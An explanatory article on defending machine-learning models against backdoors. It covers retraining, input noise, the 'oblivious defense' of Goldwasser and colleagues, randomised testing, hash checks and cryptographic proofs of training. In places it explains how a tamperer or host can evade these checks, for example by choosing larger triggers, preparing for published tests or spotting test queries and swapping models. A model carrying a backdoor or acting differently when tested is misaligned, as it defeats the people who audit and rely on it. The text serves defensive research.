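It may be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it, but the obvious remedies are unreliable. Choudhary and colleagues retrained their backdoored networks on 1% of the original data. After 20 passes, one trigger's success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9%, but two others still worked at least 99% of the time. Eggen and colleagues tried five defences, including adding noise to the weights, and none disabled the backdoor without making the model useless. In theory, retraining may have no effect at all, because the 2022 paper proves that any network has an equivalent of similar size that further training by gradient descent leaves unchanged.

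*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a backdoor can be removed without being detected. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method builds on an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last three digits, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 317 + 425, the user picks a random number, say 900, and asks for 317 + 900, which gives 217, and 425 − 900, which gives 525. Asking for 217 + 525 then gives 742, the right answer. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong, the user can repeat this with 101 different random numbers and take the most common answer, which will be wrong at most about 1% of the time.

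The same idea works on a model if the true answers follow a simple rule. In simplified form, suppose that house prices are a linear function of size, age and other features. To value a house $x$, the user picks three random houses with $x = u + v - w$ and computes

$$\text{price}(x) = \text{price}(u) + \text{price}(v) - \text{price}(w) .$$

Each of the three looks like an ordinary house, so a model that is accurate on ordinary houses will probably value them correctly. The model never receives $x$ itself, which may contain the trigger. Averaging over many such choices reduces the error further.

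Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for linear functions, polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. None of these versions requires access to the weights. The true answers only have to be close to such a function, but the user has to know that they are. No simple polynomial in a photograph's pixels determines whether it shows a cat, so the method doesn't yet apply to the models that most tests in this field examine. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

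A more familiar defense adds noise to each input and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that this disables any backdoor whose changes to the input are much smaller than the noise. But a tamperer who knows the strength of the noise can choose a larger trigger, and adding enough noise to disable that trigger might ruin the model's normal answers. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker who targets one input can corrupt the answers to everything near it without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy, so the averaged answer is corrupted too.

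### Raising the tamperer's cost

Random choices help most if the tester makes them after receiving the model, because the tamperer can't train against the specific choices. IBD-PSC's choice of layers seems to have had this effect. If a tampered model passes the test in 80% of possible settings (combinations of layer, noise strength and input), it would pass all ten of ten independent settings only about 11% of the time. In practice, settings are correlated, so the benefit is smaller. The threshold must also allow for the extra tests.

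Keeping the method secret is less dependable, since a tamperer can prepare for all the published tests at once. Secret queries don't help much against a host if they all share a recognisable style. Neither secrecy nor randomness helps against a provably undetectable backdoor, because the proofs cover tests that make random choices.

If testers run the model on their own hardware, recognisable queries aren't a problem, because no host can spot a test and swap in the original model. An owner who can't do this can check answers to real customers' requests instead of sending test queries. DiFR, which recomputes the tokens a host should have chosen, would suit this because it doesn't depend on unusual prompts.

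Comparing hashes shows whether the tested model is the one in use. Without this check, a supplier could submit a clean file for testing and deploy a different one. A trusted hash of the original also exposes Choudhary and colleagues' attack, because that attack modifies a finished classifier. The hash cannot reveal a backdoor that the trainer planted, because the original model already contains it.

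In that case the tester needs evidence about the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Their own backdoors interfere only with the random numbers, so the proof has to cover those as well. The customer can supply the random numbers, the company can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. It also suits only a customer who knows exactly how to train the model and is just renting computers, because a customer who is paying for the company's expertise has no agreed algorithm to check against.
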